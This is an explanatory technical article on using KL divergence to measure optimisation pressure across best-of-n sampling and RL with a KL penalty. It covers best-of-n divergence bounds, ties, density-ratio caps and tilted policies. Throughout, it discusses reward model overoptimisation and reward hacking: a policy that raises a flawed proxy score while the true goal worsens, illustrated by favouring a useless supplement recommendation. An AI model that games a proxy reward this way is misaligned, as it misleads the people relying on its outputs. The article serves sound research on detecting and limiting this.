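# Measuring optimisation pressure across best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and other methods

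## What optimisation pressure is and why divergence is used to measure it

Optimisation pressure is the strength with which a procedure pushes a language model's outputs towards a higher score. Developers can apply it by drawing several answers and keeping the best, retraining the model with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning it on selected examples, or rewriting its prompt. Comparing these procedures requires a common unit. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted their results against KL divergence but warned that it should not be used to compare methods.

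### Policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much chatbot answers can differ. An early model might reply with one sentence about regular bedtimes and caffeine, while a more recent one might give a formatted plan full of headings and lists.

A language model can give different responses to the same question. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the resulting distribution over responses a policy. The base policy, or reference policy, is the model before optimisation and is written $\pi_0$. The optimised policy is written $\pi$.

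Developers need a score to optimise the policy. Typically they show people alternative responses, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each pair of prompt and response a single number, called the proxy reward. The gold reward is the score that represents what the developers really want, which here might be whether the advice would help the person sleep. Gold scores require careful human judgement and are expensive, so developers optimise the proxy instead.

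The simplest way to optimise against a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The model doesn't change, but the returned responses follow a different distribution from the base policy's, so best-of-n defines an optimised policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high scorers more likely in many small steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did not train on the proxy reward $r$ alone. They subtracted a charge for moving away from the base policy:

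$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. A response receives less reward if the optimised policy makes it much more likely than the base policy did.

The amount of optimisation pressure matters because more is not always better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. As Lambert points out,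 this differs from overfitting because the model does get better at the proxy, which was never quite the right target. Finding where this stage begins requires a measure of optimisation pressure to plot the rewards against.

### KL divergence for three possible answers

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the base policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

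The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over responses drawn from the optimised policy. A response's density ratio is its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the base policy.

An invented case with small numbers makes this concrete. Suppose the base policy has only three answers to the sleep question: short plain advice with probability 0.6, a long plan with probability 0.3, and a confident recommendation of a useless supplement with probability 0.1. After optimisation the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The density ratios are then 1/3, 2 and 2, and their natural logarithms are −1.10, 0.69 and 0.69. Weighting each by the optimised policy's own probabilities gives

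$$0.2(-1.10) + 0.6(0.69) + 0.2(0.69) \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post of April 2022, illustrates the unit with a system that keeps drawing from the base policy until a response falls into a chosen set, then returns that response. The divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. It is 0.69 nats if half of all responses fall into the set, and 10 nats if one in 22,000 does. In the sleep example, returning only the supplement answer gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, the largest possible for any policy over those three answers.

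KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Weighting by the base policy's probabilities and inverting the ratio gives 0.38 nats for the same example, instead of 0.33. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, although many papers call it one.

### Totals, tokens and prompts

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the total divergence splits up exactly:

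$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

At each position $t$, the divergence compares the two policies' probabilities for the next token, given the text $y_{<t}$ that the optimised policy has already written. The total divergence is the expected sum of these comparisons. Training code splits the divergence penalty by token in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token as a difference of log-probabilities. This difference can be negative for one sampled token, but its average over the possible next tokens is never negative.

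At a given rate per token, the total divergence grows with the length of the response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. At the same rate, a 300-token answer would come to 100 nats. A figure per token is therefore not directly comparable with a figure per response, and comparing totals for responses of very different lengths also takes some care.

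Published figures are also usually averages over a set of prompts, which can hide large differences between them. If optimisation leaves the policy unchanged on 990 of 1,000 prompts and moves it by 50 nats on the other ten, the average is half a nat. Some theoretical work rules this out by limiting the divergence on each prompt separately. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), for example, uses an "information budget" that holds for every prompt. The usual training objective includes only the average divergence.

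Experimenters normally estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the optimised policy and averaging the log ratios. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, which *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls intractable in most cases. Some training code also clips extreme values of the ratio, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this clipping as a separate source of error.

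### Why KL became the usual axis

Divergence from the base policy was penalised in training before it was used to measure optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason also applies to measurement. Developers know how the base policy behaves, and a reward model trained on responses like the base policy's should be reasonably accurate on them. Divergence therefore gives a rough idea of how far optimisation has moved the model away from such responses.

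Experimenters can also control KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, "making them hard to compare". For some experiments they therefore varied $\beta$ during training to hold KL near a target, so that comparisons would be fair. They raised $\beta$, by at most 2% per update, when the measured divergence was above the target, and lowered it when the divergence was below.

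Best-of-n involves no training, but it fits on the same axis. Stiennon and colleagues gave its divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, though Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The formula depends only on $n$, so a researcher can use it to place best-of-64 on a chart without estimating anything.

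Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL. They explain that, close to the base policy, a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to the change, because the base policy has not yet been optimised for that reward, whereas the divergence grows with the square of the change. In the sleep example, moving 5 percentage points of probability from the short advice to the long plan gives a divergence of 0.006 nats, and moving 10 points gives four times as much, 0.024 nats. Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty so low ($\beta = 0.001$, with KL typically below 100) that they thought it might be unnecessary, but they still plotted their runs against KL.

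Convention is another reason for using KL. In a comment on leogao's post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which announced the 2022 paper, a reader objected that KL is not a true distance and asked why the paper used it instead of, for example, the number of training episodes. The authors replied that they had mostly followed earlier work and that their use of KL did not require a true distance. Later papers have kept the convention. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used KL as the "degree of optimization" for both best-of-n and PPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests its reward models with best-of-n at KL budgets from 0 to 5 nats, which it matches to values of n from 1 to 405.

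### Four things that equal pressure could mean

Suppose two methods have both reached a divergence of 5 nats. Before concluding that they have applied the same pressure, we need to specify what else should be the same about them. There are at least four candidates, which the literature does not always distinguish.

- **Equal proxy gain.** Both methods have raised the proxy reward by the same amount. This is what an engineer would want to know when asking how much each method has achieved.
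- **Equal loss of gold reward.** Both have fallen equally far below the best gold reward they could have had by stopping earlier. Someone worried about overoptimisation will care about this.
- **Equal change in unrelated behaviour.** Both have disturbed to the same degree the things that nobody meant to change. A model tuned on health questions may also start to answer differently about recipes or contracts.
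- **Equal chance of a rare bad output.** Both are equally likely to produce the one response in a hundred thousand that does serious harm.

A measure may pass on one of these and fail on another. In the sleep example, suppose the proxy reward is 0 for the short advice, 1 for the long plan and 2 for the supplement, which the reward model badly overrates, while the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Policy P is the optimised policy from before, and policy Q leans towards the supplement.

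| | Short advice | Long plan | Supplement | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Policy P | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Policy Q | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.02 | −0.21 |

P and Q have the same KL divergence and almost the same proxy gain, so KL is a good measure of proxy gain here, but it is a poor measure of harm. The gold reward doubles under P and turns negative under Q, and Q recommends the useless supplement about twice as often as P does. The example gives no information about unrelated behaviour because it contains only one prompt. Similarly, a published KL figure covers only the prompts that went into the average.

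### The warning of 2022

Gao and colleagues wrote that KL gives clean and consistent trends within a single method. But in section 4.1 of the paper, they objected to using it to compare "the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms", for two reasons. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, and these increase KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A very small but well-aimed change could also alter the policy's behaviour substantially while KL stays under a small limit.

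Both things can happen even in the sleep example. Suppose the short advice comes in two wordings that are equally likely under the base policy and score equally on both rewards. A policy that always picks the first wording, and otherwise behaves as before, lies 0.42 nats from the base. That is more than P's 0.33, yet neither reward changes. Conversely, a policy that never recommends the supplement, and divides that answer's probability between the other two in proportion to their base probabilities, lies only 0.11 nats away.

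Both halves of the warning are plainly right about what is possible, but Gao and colleagues do not estimate the size of either effect, which leaves open whether KL misleads in practice. KL could still be a fair guide to proxy gain across methods if real training runs use little divergence on changes like the choice of wording. A small KL limit could still offer some protection if well-aimed harmful changes are rare or require more divergence than they seem to. The questions to test are how large each effect is for the methods people use, and which of the four meanings of equal pressure it undermines.

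## How much divergence best-of-n sampling uses

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is exact only if samples never tie or repeat. When they do, the true divergence is smaller, sometimes much smaller.

### The highest of n ranks

For a single prompt, we assume for now that every response has a different proxy reward and a negligible chance of being drawn twice. We give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a draw from the base policy scores lower. A response with rank 0.9, for example, scores higher than 90% of draws. The ranks of the base policy's draws are then uniformly distributed, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

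Best-of-n returns the response with the highest of n such ranks. The highest rank lies below $v$ only if all n ranks do, which has probability $v^n$, so its density at $v$ is the derivative, $nv^{n-1}$. A single draw has density 1 everywhere. Writing $\pi_n$ for the best-of-n policy, the density ratio of a response with rank $u$ is therefore

$$\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = n\,u^{n-1},$$

a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also proves. With n = 16, the very best response becomes 16 times as likely, a response at rank 0.83 stays about as likely as before, and the median response falls to 1/2048 of its former probability.

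The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns. If $V$ is the highest of the n ranks, then, as in the derivation in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log V].$$

The remaining average is $\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log v\,dv$, which integration by parts reduces to $-1/n$. This gives the usual formula:

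$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| n | Divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. OpenAI's 2022 post describes this as the method's main limitation, since reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer.

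The post also mentions $\log n$ as a natural first guess. That would be the divergence of a stricter procedure, which keeps drawing until a response falls in the top 1/n of the base policy's distribution. For large n, there is a 37% chance that none of the n samples in best-of-n reaches the top 1/n, and it then returns a lower-ranked response. This makes the divergence of best-of-n almost one nat lower than $\log n$.

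### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A real model has a limited number of possible responses, each with some positive probability, so it can produce the same one twice. Beirami and colleagues prove how this affects the divergence.

We can lay the possible responses end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing reward, each with a length equal to its base probability. In the sleep example, the short advice runs from 0 to 0.6, the long plan from 0.6 to 0.9, and the useless supplement, which the reward model scores highest, from 0.9 to 1. Drawing from the base policy is the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the response that covers it. Best-of-n picks n random points and takes the response at the highest one. It therefore returns a response that covers the stretch from $a$ to $b$ with probability $b^n - a^n$.

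With n = 4, the three answers have probabilities of about 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The divergence is 0.52 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

The formula measures the divergence of the highest point on the line. But the user receives only the response, and learns nothing about where in its stretch the point fell. Within each stretch the highest of n points tends towards the right-hand end, whereas a single random point has no such tendency. The formula counts this difference although it has no effect on the text. Beirami and colleagues calculate the excess for each stretch. It equals the probability that best-of-n returns the response, multiplied by a KL divergence between two distributions over positions within the stretch. A KL divergence is never negative, so the excesses can only add up to zero or more:

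$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) + \text{(sum of the excesses)}.$$

In the sleep example the excess comes to 0.11 nats, of which 0.08 comes from the short advice, the answer with the longest stretch.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, under which passing two random variables through the same function cannot increase the divergence between them. He shows that the rewards of the base policy and of best-of-n have the same distributions as one function applied to an exponential random variable and to the highest of n such variables. The divergence between these two variables is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, whatever the reward. The bound is exact if the function loses no information, which requires infinitely many possible responses, a different reward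 for each, and a reward distribution without jumps or gaps.

OpenAI's post gave the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Mroueh names several papers that nevertheless treated the formula as exact for language models, including the one by Gao and colleagues.

### Pass/fail rewards

The excess can be far larger than in the sleep example. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The same arithmetic applies to any pass/fail score, such as a checker that marks maths answers right or wrong, as long as best-of-n chooses at random among samples with equal scores.

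Suppose the base policy passes half the time. Best-of-n fails only if all n samples fail, which has probability $2^{-n}$. Every passing response then has a density ratio of $2(1-2^{-n})$, and every failing one a ratio of $2\cdot 2^{-n}$. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0) = (1-2^{-n})\log\big(2(1-2^{-n})\big) + 2^{-n}\log\big(2\cdot 2^{-n}\big).$$

| n | Chance of returning a pass | True divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) |
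|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.69 | 5.91 |

The true divergence levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because selection here can at most remove the failing half of the responses. It has almost reached that limit by n = 10. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and leaves the policy practically unchanged, but a chart drawn with the formula would show the policy moving another 4.5 nats.

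So n and divergence can come apart even within one method. They can also come apart across prompts at the same n. For a base pass rate $p$, the true divergence can never exceed $-\log p$, and how close it gets depends on whether n samples are enough to find a pass. With n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats for every prompt, but an easy, a hard and a very hard problem come out quite differently:

| Base pass rate | Pass rate with best-of-100 | True divergence (nats) |
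|---|---|---|
| 90% | practically 100% | 0.11 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 2.94 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.34 |

On the easy problem, most responses already succeed, so best-of-100 changes little. On the very hard one, all 100 samples usually fail, so it returns a typical response. The divergence comes near the formula's value only on the middle problem.

Putting the formula on the horizontal axis amounts to plotting n on a different scale. Any error in the formula overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves of reward against KL conservative, because at any given divergence best-of-n does at least as well as the curves show. In comparisons with reinforcement learning, whose divergence researchers estimate from samples, this error makes only best-of-n look worse than it is.

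### Estimating the true divergence

How much this matters for ordinary text depends on how often the base policy gives the same response twice. If no two responses share a reward, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws from the base policy are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, so the formula's value of 5.91 nats could be much too high. Long, varied answers are far less likely to repeat than in this example, so the formula should be accurate for them at any practical n, unless the scores tie.

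They also prove that the error eventually grows at least as fast as $\log(n\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the base probability of the highest-reward response. Once n is well above $1/\varepsilon$, best-of-n almost always finds that response, so further samples change almost nothing.

They also propose an estimator for the cases where the formula fails. It requires only the base probability $\varepsilon_n$ of the response that best-of-n actually returned. The estimator treats this response as the top one on the line, covering the stretch from $1-\varepsilon_n$ to 1, and treats everything below it as a continuum without repeats. With $q = (1-\varepsilon_n)^n$, the probability that all n points fall below that stretch, the estimate is

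$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon_n} + q\left(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon_n) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

averaged over returned responses. For the model with two outputs and n = 10 it gives 0.687 nats, against a true value of 0.685 and the formula's 1.40.

The estimate never exceeds the formula. Whether its average can fall below the true divergence is an open question. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate would be an upper bound if it used the probability of the response with the highest reward, but a user doesn't generally know which response that is. They conjecture that the average of the practical version is also an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated cases agreed with this.

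They first tested the estimator on distributions small enough to calculate the divergence exactly. With 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 equally likely responses, the true divergence levelled off at about the point where n reached the number of responses, and the estimator followed it closely. A harder case had five responses, of which the best had probability 1 in 10,000 and the others shared the rest equally. The true divergence stalled near 1.4 nats once best-of-n had settled on the best of the four common responses. It rose again, towards a ceiling of 9.2 nats, only when n approached 10,000 and the rare response began to turn up. The formula rises smoothly and misses this plateau. The estimator tracked the true curve on average, but individual estimates varied a good deal, depending on whether the run included the rare response.

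The paper then tests four prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. On prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter bound proved in the paper. The problem therefore arises in a real model, but four hand-picked prompts can't show how common it is. The rewards were the response's likelihood and its brevity, whereas a typical application would use a learned reward model. Rewarding likelihood is an especially severe test, because the winner is the response the model is most likely to repeat.

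The estimator can overstate the divergence for pass/fail scores because it uses the probability of a single response and assumes that no two responses share a reward. If thousands of different answers pass the checker, each has a tiny probability, and the estimator returns almost exactly the formula's 1.40 nats at n = 10. The true value is still 0.69 if best-of-n breaks ties at random. Using the probability of each reward level instead of each response corrects this. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* gives such a tie-corrected calculation and also notes that ties put a ceiling on the divergence.

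### The win rate against the base policy

Ranks also give a simple measure of the improvement that comes with this divergence. The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n response has a higher proxy reward than a fresh response from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the base policy, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as its opponent. Without ties, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general.

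The bound is 67% for n = 2, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Most of the win rate therefore comes at small n, and going from 16 to 1,000 samples triples the divergence but adds only 6 percentage points. Under the pass/fail reward, the win rate never rises above 75%, because half of the opponent's responses also pass and tie.

Duplicate samples affect the win rate much less than the divergence. If two base draws have a one-in-a-million chance of being identical, then at n = 1,000 the win rate is at most 0.05 percentage points below the value its formula gives, while the divergence could be 2 nats below the value given by its formula. The win rate is therefore the more stable measure for comparing two best-of-n runs by proxy gain. It does not measure gold reward, because wins are determined by proxy score.

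### No response becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n also obeys a limit on individual responses, which needs no assumption about ties, repeats or the quality of the reward model. Let $A$ be any set of responses to a prompt. Best-of-n can return a member of $A$ only if at least one of its n samples belongs to $A$. The probability that at least one of n events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, and here each has probability $\pi_0(A)$. So

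$$\pi_n(A) \le 1-\big(1-\pi_0(A)\big)^n \le n\,\pi_0(A).$$

If $A$ contains one response, the density ratio of that response is at most n. The argument also covers larger sets, such as all responses that recommend a useless supplement, whatever their wording. It applies to soft best-of-n too, which chooses among the samples at random but favours high scores (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025).

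Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) introduce *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, and derive the same cap from an exact formula. A response's best-of-n probability is its base probability times two factors. The first is at most 1 and is smaller for lower-ranked responses, and the second lies between 1 and n. The product of the two factors is close to n for responses that are both rare and highly rated.

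A cap of $n$ on the density ratio also limits the divergence to at most $\log n$, because the divergence is an average of the ratio's logarithm. But a limit on the divergence doesn't cap the density ratio in the same way. If the base policy produces responses from some set once in a million draws, best-of-16 can return one of them at most 16 times in a million, however badly the reward model overrates them. A policy known only to have a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, the formula's value for n = 16, could produce responses from that set 16% of the time. If it otherwise behaved exactly like the base policy, its divergence would be only 1.77 nats, because the logarithm of a density ratio of 160,000 is only 12 nats, and that value applies in only 16% of cases.

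*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) therefore treats the largest density ratio and the averages of powers of the ratio as separate quantities. Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order $\alpha$, connect the two. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios, until in the limit only the largest counts. For best-of-16, Mroueh's upper bounds are 1.84 nats at order 1, 2.11 at order 2, 2.52 at order 10 and 2.77 in the limit. Under the no-ties formula, the KL divergence is within one nat of the largest log ratio at any n. The gap can be much wider for other policies, as in the example above, where the KL divergence is 1.77 nats and the largest log ratio is 12.

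The cap is most directly relevant to the chance of a rare bad output, one of the four meanings of equal pressure. It also limits average damage, because on any scale of harm that starts at zero, the expected harm under best-of-n is at most n times that of the base policy. But the cap is reassuring only if the base policy produces bad outputs at a rate well below 1/n. In the sleep example, the base policy recommends the supplement 10% of the time, and best-of-16 recommends it 81% of the time.

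The cap also limits only how much likelier a response can become, not how much rarer. Best-of-16 cuts the short, sound advice from 60% of answers to about 0.03%. If a reward model happens to score cautious answers below the rest, best-of-n can almost eliminate them without coming near the cap.

The cap holds only when best-of-n chooses once per response. Beirami and colleagues also analyse blockwise best-of-n, which draws n candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Their bound on its divergence is the no-ties formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks, and the caps on the density ratio for each block multiply together. Choosing the best of four for each of ten blocks can use up to 6.4 nats, ten times as much as choosing once among four complete answers, and can make a particular response about a million times as likely as it was without selection.

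## The most reward obtainable at a given divergence

Best-of-27 diverges from the base policy by 2.33 nats when samples never tie or repeat. We can judge whether that is a lot for the reward it gains by comparing it with the smallest divergence at which any policy could achieve the same gain. The benchmark is the policy with the highest average reward within a given divergence of the base policy. This policy has a simple form, and it is the one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for.

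### The tilted policy

Averaged over responses, the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues used for training becomes, for a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its scaled reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

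This is the tilted policy. The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why it is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$ at all,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

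The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the tilted policy is the only optimum. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give a similar derivation in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

The identity also applies to a fixed divergence budget. Let $K$ be the divergence of the tilted policy $\pi^*$ for some $\beta$, and let $\pi$ be any other policy with a divergence of at most $K$. Applying the identity to both policies shows that the average reward of $\pi$ is lower by at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so no policy within the budget has a higher average reward than the tilted one. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) use this bound to show that if the average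 reward of $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats. Two methods that are both nearly optimal at the same budget must therefore produce similar distributions of responses.

In the sleep example, the proxy rewards were 0 for the short advice, 1 for the long plan and 2 for the useless supplement. Tilting with $\beta = 0.94$ multiplies a response's weight by 2.9 for each point of reward and gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.38 and 0.36. The divergence is 0.33 nats, the same as for policies P and Q, but the average proxy reward is higher, at 1.10 compared with 1.00 for P and 1.02 for Q. Tilting is optimal only for the score it uses, which here is the proxy reward, and the average gold reward falls from 0.20 to almost zero.

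Calculating the tilted policy takes a minute when there are three possible answers, but it is infeasible for a language model because the correct probability of the next token depends on the rewards of every possible continuation. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Reinforcement learning would produce the tilted policy if training worked perfectly, but PPO and similar algorithms can only approximate it.

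### The square-root limit

How much reward the tilted policy gains depends on how the rewards of the base policy's responses are spread. Suppose that for some prompt they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the divergence from $\pi^*$ is never negative, the identity above implies for any policy with divergence $K$ and any positive $\beta$ that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \beta K + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \beta K + \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

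The last step uses the standard formula for the average of an exponential of a Gaussian variable. Since the inequality holds for every $\beta$, we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives this short proof. A divergence of half a nat allows a gain of at most one standard deviation, 2 nats allow at most two, and 8 nats at most four. Doubling the maximum gain requires four times the divergence.

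The tilted policy reaches the limit exactly. Multiplying a Gaussian distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged. A shift of $g$ standard deviations has a divergence of $g^2/2$ nats.

The proof applies to any reward that is Gaussian under the base policy, even one that is not being optimised. If gold scores are Gaussian, it therefore limits how far the average gold score can rise and, with the sign reversed, how far it can fall. A policy at 0.5 nats, for example, cannot have lowered the average gold score by more than one standard deviation, however bad its proxy.

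The square-root relation that Bai and colleagues explained for policies close to the base holds at any distance when rewards are Gaussian. Mroueh proves that the same relation limits the gain for all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values become rare at least as fast as those of a Gaussian distribution. He emphasises that this limit comes from the rewards of the base policy's responses, so a better optimisation algorithm cannot raise it. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses the version for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, where the gain at divergence $K$ is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}$.

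When high rewards are more common than under a Gaussian distribution, a given gain in reward requires less divergence. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, for instance, a gain of two standard deviations requires only 0.90 nats, and a gain of ten requires 7.6 nats instead of the 50 required under a Gaussian. The same number of nats therefore corresponds to different proxy gains for different reward models, even when the optimisation is perfect.

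### Best-of-n with Gaussian rewards

With Gaussian rewards, we can compare best-of-n with the optimum. The average reward of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, and the no-ties formula gives its divergence. The last column gives the divergence at which the tilted policy achieves the same gain.

| n | Gain (standard deviations) | Best-of-n (nats) | Tilted policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
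| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |

Best-of-n needs between 12% and 21% more divergence than the optimal tilted policy to reach the same reward, and the excess shrinks as n grows. The relative difference in reward at equal divergence is smaller. Best-of-27 gains 2.00 standard deviations at a divergence of 2.33 nats, where the tilted policy would gain 2.16.

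On a chart of proxy gain against KL, these two policies fall almost on the same curve, but they differ more in how often they produce extreme responses. Best-of-27 can make no response more than 27 times as likely as it was under the base policy, whereas the tilted policy's density ratio keeps rising with the reward. At the same gain of two standard deviations, best-of-27 returns a response from the base policy's top-scoring thousandth 2.7% of the time, and the tilted policy does so 14% of the time. If a reward model's worst errors are among its highest scores, the tilted policy is much more exposed to them.

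### Drift that the reward ignores

All the divergence in both policies goes towards increasing reward. Gao and colleagues warned that other policies might also diverge in ways that don't increase it. The Gaussian case shows how much this difference can matter.

Suppose two features describe each response, independent of each other and each following a standard normal distribution under the base policy. The reward is equal to one feature and ignores the other, which could be the formality of the tone. Raising the rewarded feature by two standard deviations requires 2 nats. Now suppose that training also happens to shift the tone by four standard deviations. For independent features the divergences add up, so the total is

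$$\frac{2^2}{2} + \frac{4^2}{2} = 10 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy has still gained only two standard deviations of reward, while the limit for 10 nats is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Judged by divergence alone, it would seem to have been under five times as much optimisation pressure as a tilted policy with the same reward.

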